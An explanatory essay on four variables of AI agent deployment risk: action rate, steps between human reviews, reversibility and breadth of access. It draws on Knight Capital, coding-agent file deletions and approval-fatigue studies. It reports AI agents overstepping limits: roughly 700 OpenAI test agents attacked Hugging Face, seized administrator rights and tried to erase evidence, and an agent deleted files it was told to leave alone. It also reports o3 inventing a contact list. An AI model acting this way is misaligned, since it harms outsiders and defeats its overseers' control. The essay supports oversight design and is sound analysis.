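# Action rate, human review, reversibility and access as sources of risk in deployed AI systems

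## From "tool or agent" to four measurable variables

A chatbot that only answers questions leaves people to act on the answers. Many newer AI systems also run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. People often describe the risk of such a system with one word, "agent", or one number, its level of autonomy. Both omit most of the factors that determine how bad an accident gets.

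A company rents cloud storage, disk space in somebody else's data centre. Over the years it has collected 12,000 volumes (virtual disks) that nobody seems to use, and it wants an AI system to clear them out. It could set the job up in four ways:

- The system lists the volumes that look unused. A person reads the list and does any deleting by hand.
- The system proposes a deletion, waits until a person says yes, deletes, and proposes the next one.
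- The system deletes on its own around the clock and sends a person a report every night.
- A hundred copies of the system delete in parallel, and nobody checks.

The same model can do all four jobs and make the same mistake in each. Suppose it assumes that any volume nobody has opened for 90 days is no longer needed, but the accounts department opens its archive only once a year. Somebody may well spot the archive on the list, but the hundred copies would delete it within minutes.

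### An old warning

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described this kind of problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) considered a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it finishes. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine needs to be very sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

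The second half of that conditional, about getting the purpose right, is the subject of a good deal of later AI safety research. The first half describes the circumstances in which a wrong purpose becomes harmful, and it explicitly names speed and irrevocability. The missing "data" are a matter of review. Wiener thought that power over a machine is worth little to an operator who does not know when to use it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his body is.

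Two of his examples describe failures with different causes. A driver sees the wall, but the car hits it before the driver can brake. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped the line. The line was slow enough for him to switch it off on any morning, but he went too long without checking it.

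### Tool and agent

Half a century later the argument ran along a different line. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique in May 2012 of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with machines more intelligent than people. One of his complaints, reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He defined both as programs with two steps, and they share the first:

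1. Work out which action scores highest on some measure, given the data at hand.
2. A tool then explains the result to its user: what the action is, what it would probably lead to on the way, which other actions also score well. An agent carries the action out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky believed that practically all software works this way or easily could. Wherever programmers can separate calculating the best action from acting on it, he thought, they can have the program display the result instead of executing it. He saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its users, since it has no wants that trickery would serve. He therefore concluded that a general AI would be far safer in tool mode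 than in agent mode.

The Google Maps comparison came out of an exchange a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn argued that a system that only answers questions can easily be turned into one that acts. Somebody only has to connect a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it for the best next move and carries out each answer. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner manages to connect the car to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Making such connections turned out to be quite tempting, and by 2025 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) could list OpenAI's Operator and Cognition's Devin among commercial products that act on a user's behalf. Tallinn's point also implies, though he did not say so, that any danger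 the master program adds comes from the setup around the model, since the program changes nothing inside it.

Karnofsky's critics mostly objected to the display step. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) considered what a superintelligent tool would output. Its best plan would be a string of commands, grants and emails, seldom an explicit "kill everyone", and people could judge it only by its summary. If the designers scored summaries by whether people later agreed that they were good, the tool might present a plan to lobotomise humanity as a universal cure. Armstrong did find that a tool, unlike an agent, gains nothing from a plan that is visibly murderous from the start, because people carrying it out by hand would stop after the first murder or two. But a tool that ranks plans by their success would then favour plans that nobody can stop once they are under way, which recreates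 Wiener's irrevocable machine with people carrying out the actions. He judged tool AI "slightly safer" than a free agent, "but not by much".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that a program implementing it still has to model its user and choose what to tell them, which can go wrong in many ways. He also disputed the claim about ordinary software, arguing that computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, but that people notice the software that talks to them. Even so, a comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's under Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, stops short of denying "a safety differential" between the two designs.

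A systems administrator in the same discussion described how the line gets crossed in everyday work. The administrator writes a script that answers a question. Once the script answers reliably, it gets the power to act, with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without wrecking things took long experience and many errors, and the scripts still produced surprises. (Gwern Branwen later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools in general tend to go this way.)

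### Sorting the four deployments

Under Karnofsky's definitions, the storage system that makes a list is a tool, and the hundred copies are agents. The single copy that reports every night is also an agent, so the definitions don't distinguish it from the hundred, even though somebody will look at its work within a day and nobody will ever look at theirs. The system that asks before each deletion fits both versions of the second step, because it displays its proposal and then executes it after a yes. One person will call it a tool because a human decides, and another will call it an agent because the program does the deleting, but settling that disagreement won't help the company assess the system's risk.

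Karnofsky, however, was asking whether a very capable system would have a motive to mislead its users, and for that question it matters more whether the system has a goal than how many deletions it makes in an hour. He also allowed for degrees between tool and agent. A tool that needed more data could at first submit each proposal for collecting it to a person, and its makers could let it skip particular reviews once those steps had proved to work as intended. The design choice then becomes how many steps the system may take without human review.

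*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that "agent" still has no standard definition and compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The storage system that only makes a list could fall outside OpenAI's definition, because a person does the clearing-out, but could still meet Anthropic's if it chooses which records to query. The vagueness also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an instruction at all because they could not tell how extensively the system might act on it.

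### The four variables

Measuring a few properties of a deployment is more useful than classifying a system as a tool or an agent. A *deployment* is a model together with its tools, permissions, users and review arrangements. An *action* is one tool call or command by an AI system that changes something outside the model or sends information out. (A tool call is a request from the model that makes another program run, and is unrelated to Karnofsky's tools.) Deleting a volume and emailing a customer are actions, but looking up when somebody last opened a volume and showing an answer to the person who asked for it are not.

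Four variables then describe a deployment:

- *Action rate* is the number of actions per unit of time, summed over all copies of the system working in parallel. Its unit is actions per hour, or per second for fast systems.
- *Steps between reviews* is the number of actions that the system takes between two moments at which a person examines what it has done or proposes to do. The time between those moments is the review interval, so the variable equals action rate times review interval. Its unit is actions.
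- *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo an action's effects, at what cost and within what time. Hours or days measure the recovery window, the period during which undoing is still possible; money or working hours measure the cost.
- *Breadth of access* covers the systems, data, money and people that the deployment's credentials and connections let it affect. It has no single natural unit. Counts of systems and records will do, with a spending limit where money is involved.

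The figures for the storage job are invented but plausible. One copy deletes a volume every ten seconds when nothing delays it, and a person takes a minute over each approval.

| Deployment | Action rate (per hour) | Review interval | Steps between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists only | 0 | a person reads the whole list | 0 |
| Asks before each deletion | 60 | 1 minute | 1 |
| Deletes, reports nightly | 360 | 24 hours | 8,640 |
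| Hundred copies, no review | 36,000 | none | no limit |

The hundred copies process all 12,000 volumes in twenty minutes. The single copy needs about 33 hours, so its first nightly report arrives while at least 3,360 volumes remain. A person who reads the report promptly and recognises the accounts archive in it can stop the run, though the archive may already be gone.

Whether it is too late depends on reversibility. The table has no column for reversibility or breadth of access, and the descriptions of the four deployments don't specify either. The storage provider may keep deleted volumes for thirty days or wipe them at once. The system's credentials may cover only the 12,000 suspect volumes or the whole cloud account, including the customer database and the backups. These differences can overturn the order in which most people would rank the deployments. Suppose the nightly deployment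 has a thirty-day recovery window and the one that asks first has none. If the nightly deployment deletes the archive, a person sees it in the morning report and restores it. If a tired person approves the wrong volume at four in the afternoon in the other deployment, the archive is permanently lost, so the deployment with more human involvement does more harm.

The company controls all four variables. It decides how many copies to start, when somebody reads a report, how long deleted data stay recoverable and which credentials to hand over, and it can change any of these without changing the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes per action, which also affects expected loss (the sum of each harm's probability times its size), but the company usually has little control over a model's error rate.

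The variables also differ in this respect from most attempts to measure "agenticness". Lassiter and Bent organise theirs around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, and treat each as a capability to test with benchmarks. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it would be a poor way to compare the nightly deployment with the hundred copies, because the same model, with the same capabilities, does the deleting in both.

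### Why one ladder is not enough

Most people who find "tool or agent" too crude replace it with a scale of autonomy levels. The one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang is among the clearest. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the system for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and work with the system and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback while the system leads. An *approver* hears from the system only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

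The rungs track human involvement, so they give some information about review, but they don't specify how fast the system acts, what it can access or whether anyone can repair the results. The storage deployment that asks first fits the approver's rung if the company counts deletion as consequential. The nightly deployment and the hundred copies are both at or near the observer's rung, though the copies together act a hundred times as fast.

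Feng, McDonald and Zhang recognize that a system's rung does not measure its risk. They treat autonomy and agency (roughly, what a system's tools enable it to do) as properties that can be adjusted separately. They say that building a system for the observer's rung may be justifiable in a closed environment from which no effects escape, which is a condition on access. They also argue that a system that needs only a single click of approval to earn its own revenue is about as risky as one that needs no click, even though the two sit on different rungs. Their proposed certificates of autonomy would lapse whenever the developer added a new tool or moved the system to a new environment, so even in their scheme the level describes a deployment rather than a model alone.

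The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions of AI many governments borrow, also classifies systems by autonomy. OECD (2022) listed "action autonomy" as one of many criteria, alongside others such as a system's task and area of application. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) uses a shorter scale with four levels of action autonomy, starting from "no-action autonomy", according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The 2026 paper also separates autonomy from agency, but it defines agency as forming goals, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy, which is not what Feng, McDonald and Zhang mean by it. Its examples of things that operate independently without reasoning about goals are a thermostat and a basic autonomous vehicle. A faulty car can kill somebody while a faulty thermostat leaves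 a room cold, and neither autonomy nor agency in the OECD's sense accounts for that difference.

Lawmakers have adopted the same habit. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven legal frameworks, lists a "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" as one of four recurring failures in how those frameworks define agentic AI.

Ladders are still useful to a designer deciding when a program should interrupt its user, who will learn more from the five roles than from a count of actions per hour. But a rung is a poor measure of danger because it combines several quantities that vary separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe a system that can call only a calculator and runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations without supervision. It has very little agency and a great deal of autonomy, which puts it on or near the observer's rung, along with the hundred copies that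 have the power to delete. A calculator call changes nothing outside the model, so most of what the first system does is not even an action, and the worst it can produce is a wrong figure that somebody later relies on. The hundred copies can empty the company's storage in twenty minutes, and if their credentials reach the backups, the company may have nothing to restore from.

Suppose the company can change only one setting to make its riskiest deployment safer. It could run one copy instead of a hundred. It could have a person review every deletion, which would take 200 working hours at a minute each. It could pay to keep deleted volumes for thirty days, or limit the credentials to the volumes on the list. Which of the four variables should it tighten to reduce the harm most?

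## Action rate

Running one copy of the storage system instead of a hundred would cut its action rate from 36,000 deletions an hour to 360. The only drawback for the company would be that the job takes longer. Whether the change makes the job safer depends on what people can do with the extra time.

Action rate counts all parallel copies together because they usually share one model, one set of instructions and one person who can switch them off. If a dashboard lists each copy separately, a hundred copies can look slow even when their combined rate is high.

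People easily confuse action rate with other measures of how fast or how long an AI system works. One is token speed, the rate at which a model produces tokens (fragments of words). A model can write a forty-page report at a hundred tokens a second without taking any action, but it may need only a dozen tokens for a command that deletes a storage volume.

Another candidate is the "time horizon" published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR (2026) defines it as the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. These figures are human working time, and METR adds that AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish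 a five-hour task in twenty minutes, and the horizon doesn't show whether it would need ten commands or a thousand. The horizon is also not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, a common misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects.

How long a system runs unattended falls under the review interval, not the action rate. A deployment that sends one email a day has a very low action rate, even if it runs for a month with nobody watching.

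### One action or 48,000?

In September 2026 a software developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on that post, which has since disappeared, so the figures come only from the developer.

A developer gave an AI agent eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files. A cleanup process followed the junctions and removed around 55,550 files, when it should have removed only about 7,300.

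An action is one tool call or command by an AI system. If the agent started the cleanup with a single command, it took one action, which caused the loss of 48,218 files. Calling a deletion tool once for each file would have done the same damage in about 55,000 actions. One action in 103 seconds is about 35 an hour, a lower rate than that of the storage deployment that waits for a person to approve every deletion.

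Counting effects instead of actions would be hard to do consistently. The cleanup also destroyed the file copies and history stored in the project's Git repository (its record of past versions), which could count as one effect or many thousands. Commands are discrete and logged, and a reviewer can approve or refuse them. It seems better to keep counting actions and to record the number of effects per action alongside the rate. For the cleanup, that number is about 55,550, and the files disappeared at roughly 540 a second.

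A low action rate does not guarantee safety when a single action can do serious harm. An agent working for the software company PocketOS caused damage with only one call.

### Actions before anyone can stop them

For safety, the useful number is how many actions a deployment completes between its first wrong action and the moment it stops. This equals the action rate multiplied by people's reaction time, which has three parts:

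actions before the stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

| Action rate | 10-second reaction | 10-minute reaction | 8-hour reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 an hour | 0 or 1 | 10 | 480 |
| 360 an hour | 1 | 60 | 2,880 |
| 36,000 an hour | 100 | 6,000 | 288,000 |
| 1,000 a second | 10,000 | 600,000 | 28.8 million |

A ten-second reaction assumes that somebody is watching the screen with a working off-switch within reach. Ten minutes would be fast for an engineer who has to wake up first, and eight hours represents a night when nobody is on call. The figures also assume that the system always has more to do. The hundred storage copies finish all 12,000 volumes in twenty minutes, so any slower reaction comes too late to stop any of their work.

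Like the formula for steps between reviews, this one multiplies the action rate by a length of time. But here the time is the reaction time, which runs from the first wrong action until the system has stopped, possibly well after a person has looked at its work.

A daily average can mislead because it hides bursts. A deployment that sits idle for 23 hours and then deletes 8,640 volumes in the last hour has the same daily average as the steady single copy, 360 an hour. If the reaction takes ten minutes, the steady copy deletes 60 volumes before it stops, and the bursty one can delete 1,440. The formula should therefore use the deployment's highest rate over any period as long as the reaction time.

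People can also notice a problem long before anyone stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them that no such list existed. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person stepped in to end the search. The episode unfolded slowly and people spotted the mistake early, but they had no quick way to make a correction last.

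### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One morning its order router, SMARS, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. SMARS was ordinary software with no language model in it, but few cases of a machine acting faster than its operators could respond have such a detailed public record. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

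A router like SMARS receives a customer's order, the "parent", and splits it into smaller "child" orders that it sends to the exchanges. Knight used a function called Power Peg for this until 2003, but left the code on its servers afterwards. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight's technicians installed new code that reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. One technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August that server received orders carrying the flag, ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

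The faulty code handled 212 parent orders from customers. SMARS turned them into millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. In the terms used here, the child orders are actions and the trades are effects. There were nearly 1,500 trades a second, or about 19,000 for every parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was about $10 million a minute.

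From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", all before trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior people at Knight noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. They spent the 45 minutes deciding what to do.

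The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the limits that applied. Under heavy volume, it also lagged and produced inaccurate reports. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused more incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

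That attempted repair depended on a correct diagnosis, which the team did not have, but they could have disconnected the router without one. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Knight's trouble began on a single server, whereas in July 2026 many AI agents acting in parallel attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents, which were its own, a cybersecurity test. METR later found that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Posting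 there also counts as an action because it changes something outside the model.

The dates come from Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and from Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*:

- 9 July: the attack begins.
- 13 July: the attack ends. (METR's review gives its length as six days.)
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it. OpenAI gets in touch about the attack, unaware that its own agents carried it out.
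- 19 July: OpenAI starts to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and realises that both companies are looking at the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible.

OpenAI therefore took eleven days to identify an attack that was over in less than a week, too late to prevent any of the agents' actions. Hugging Face found the agents in its network after three days and needed many more hours to contain and remove them, according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek news report. Its staff then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. By Willison's timeline, the agents had taken less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. The Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face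 hack* (2026) reported that they also tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done, though Hugging Face thought they did this badly.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed or achieved nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical report, said the agents had made every destructive call to the cloud service with a "dry run" setting, which simulates a command without carrying it out. The actions far outnumbered the effects, the reverse of the 48,000-file case.

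The 700 agents took 17,600 actions over five days, or about 25 each. That averages fewer than 150 an hour, less than half the rate of the single storage copy. The agents must have acted much faster at times, and the true number of actions may be higher, because Hugging Face published its count a month before METR established how many agents had taken part. At the average rate, the agents took about 10,500 actions in the three days before Hugging Face found them, and would have taken about 440 if it had found them in three hours. A cap of 360 actions an hour would not have lowered the average.

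### Is speed dangerous in itself?

In its order against Knight, the SEC warned that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The argument behind that warning goes roughly like this:

1. Every system sometimes acts wrongly, and some faults repeat.
2. People need a certain minimum time to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the system, and this time does not shrink when the system gets faster.
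3. Each wrong action does harm as soon as it takes effect, and the harm adds up.
4. Automated systems can complete many actions within that minimum time.
5. Therefore, at the same error rate per action, a faster system does more harm before anybody stops it.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute after Knight. The third holds only where the effects are irreversible or expensive to undo. The second is too weak in one respect, because speed can also lengthen the reaction time. Knight's monitoring tool became less accurate as trades accumulated, and Hugging Face said that agents like those that attacked it increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". If doubling the action rate also doubles the time people need to make sense of the evidence, four times as many actions occur before they can react.

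Defenders can also use fast machines, which would weaken the second premise. Hugging Face tried this during the incident. It first used Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails, and then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Forlini does not report how much time Hugging Face lost as a result.

The main objection is that speed multiplies errors only when review fails to keep pace. A system that has to wait for approval before each deletion can go no faster than the person approving it. If nobody reviews anything, going slowly doesn't help. If the storage system is wrong about one volume in a thousand, it will wrongly delete 12 of the 12,000 volumes whether the job takes twenty minutes or 33 hours, unless somebody checks its work in the meantime. When a systematic fault makes a long run of actions wrong in the same way,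 the total depends even more on when somebody checks. On this view, a company could ignore action rate and track only the number of actions between reviews.

As long as the company alone bears the harm, I think this objection is largely correct.

However, other people may also need time to react, and they receive no approval requests. Suppose a hundred copies of an AI system write complaints to a town's planning office, and a hundred employees each check and approve one email a minute. Every email may be reasonable, but the office receives 6,000 an hour and can no longer do its job. A person reviews every step, so the harm comes entirely from the rate.

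Knight's errors also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, its trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, but none of them had any say in how Knight supervised its router. Hugging Face likewise had no part in OpenAI's test. Reid and colleagues argue that as agents interact across organisational boundaries, whoever deployed them loses access to the controls for many failures.

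The risk that a high action rate poses to outsiders depends on how many actions per hour reach the same person or organisation, compared with how quickly that person or organisation can respond. A high total rate is not always bad. Six thousand emails an hour would hardly trouble anyone if each went to a different office.

### Limits, halts and switches

Stock markets faced this problem well before AI agents did, and their main remedy is automated controls. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to set credit and capital thresholds in advance and block orders that would exceed them. Brokers must also block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed set limits on price or size. These limits can apply to single orders or to orders placed "over a short period of time", which makes part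 of the rule a rate limit.

Where a limit is checked matters as much as the limit itself. Knight had controls on orders before they reached its router, SMARS, but its controls on the router's output were inadequate, and it had no means of comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The rule requires a check immediately before orders go to the market. Likewise, in the case of the deleted files, a cap on the agent's tool calls would have let its one cleanup command through, whereas a cap on deletions per minute, enforced by the file system, would have interrupted the cleanup after the first few hundred files.

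Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the limit would have stopped the orders within the first second or so, before anyone noticed a problem. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. In October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends, among other lessons for brokers, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

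A kill switch that a person has to press is a weaker remedy, because it shortens only the last part of the reaction time. At Knight, most of the delay came earlier, while staff tried to work out what was wrong.

Trading halts give everyone, including outsiders, time to think, and nobody has to establish who is at fault before one begins. American exchanges suspend all share trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, they close until the next day. They also pause trading in individual stocks for five minutes when prices move too far too quickly.

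AI agents also run into rate limits in 2026, though most of these exist for reasons other than safety. Model providers cap the requests and tokens a customer may use per minute, chiefly to share out computing capacity, and many websites cap the requests they accept from one client. A provider's cap limits how often the model can decide to act, but it does not restrict a script the model has already started. In its 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications, the software security foundation OWASP recommends rate limits for systems with too much power to act. It reasons that reducing the number of unwanted actions in a given time leaves more chance to discover them before the damage is serious. Reid and colleagues recommend related controls, such as automatic checks for anomalies when one agent hands work to another, and checkpoints from which an operator can cancel or roll back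 a long task.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar, but it does not limit how fast the system may act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that many agents may not count as high-risk, and that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

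A company can set its own limit by rearranging the earlier formula, dividing the number of wrong actions it could tolerate by its reaction time. If the storage company could tolerate losing 60 volumes and has an engineer who can stop the system within ten minutes, it can allow 360 deletions an hour, the rate of one copy. If nobody would react for eight hours, the limit falls to 7.5 an hour. The job would then take more than two months, and the company would do better to pay somebody to check on the system at night.

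## Steps between human reviews

An engineer who checks on the storage system every hour through the night cuts the steps between reviews from 8,640 to 360. The company gains nothing if the engineer can't recognise a wrong deletion. Steps between reviews measures only how often a person looks, and someone who looks at every action can still let most of the harmful ones through. The value of a review depends on the *catch rate*, which is the share of harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops or reports.

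### Before, during or after the action

Under approval before action, nothing happens until a person says yes. Interruption takes place while the system works: a person watches and stops it when something looks wrong. Review after action finds errors that the system has already made, and can repair only what is still recoverable. Each suits different errors, even with an attentive reviewer who knows the subject:

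| Error | Approval before action | Interruption | Review after action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong action, reversible | can prevent it | usually too late | can repair it |
| One wrong action, irreversible | can prevent it | usually too late | too late |
| A long run of wrong actions | can prevent all of it | can save the rest of the run | can stop it at the next review |
| Harm hidden in a routine-looking command | likely to miss it | may notice the effects | may find the effects |
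| Harmless-looking actions that add up to harm | likely to miss it | may notice the pattern | may find the pattern |

A developer can sometimes stop a slow command before it finishes. The cleanup that deleted 48,218 files ran for 103 seconds, so a developer watching the folder could have saved some of them, but only if they had realised in time what the command was doing.

Approval is weakest when the request doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent ran exactly that command, and the tool also overwrote one of the project's source files with a comment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports of file damage. It points out that a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever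 code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* proposes trying each command in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and giving the approver a short report of its effects.

Approving actions one at a time also makes it harder to see what they do together. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and uploads the file. A reviewer who judges each request separately might approve all three.

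In practice people mix the methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people set limits in advance, followed the work as it happened and checked the result afterwards, and that how carefully they did so depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 57% watched the agent and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited what it did. For the rest, review after action probably means reading the finished code, which may not show that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

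### Turns and interruptions in Claude Code

The best public data on how often people step in come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company measured the length of *turns* in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent acting every ten seconds, like the single storage copy, would take four or five actions in the median turn and about 270 in a 45-minute turn.

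Turn length is only a rough guide to the review interval. A user who approves every command may review a dozen actions within one turn. If approvals are switched off, the user may start the next turn without reading what happened in the last. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

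Anthropic found a similar drop in human review on its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. "Involvement" also covers far more than approval. Anthropic suggests the gap arises because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more.

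Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign that experienced users have not given up oversight but changed its form, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may well be right. But an interruption rate is not a catch rate, and the two can move in opposite directions:

- interruption rate = interrupted turns ÷ all turns
- catch rate = harmful actions that a reviewer stops or reports ÷ harmful actions that the reviewer sees

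Suppose a user interrupts 90 times in 1,000 turns that contain ten harmful actions. The interruption rate is 9%, but the catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 90 interruptions concern something else, to 100%, if ten of them stop the ten harmful actions.

Users probably interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than preventing a risky action. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked developers directly. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder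 work, or because, without approval prompts, interrupting is the only way left to reject an action.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses reduce the number of steps between reviews without requiring people to watch more closely, but they depend on the model registering some doubt. If a system is confident that nobody needs a storage volume left unopened for 90 days, it could delete the accounts archive without asking.

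### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention as they handle many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. High approval rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because if one command in a hundred is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Measuring the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch requires knowing which requests are harmful, which evaluators can do most reliably by planting harmful requests themselves.

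Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

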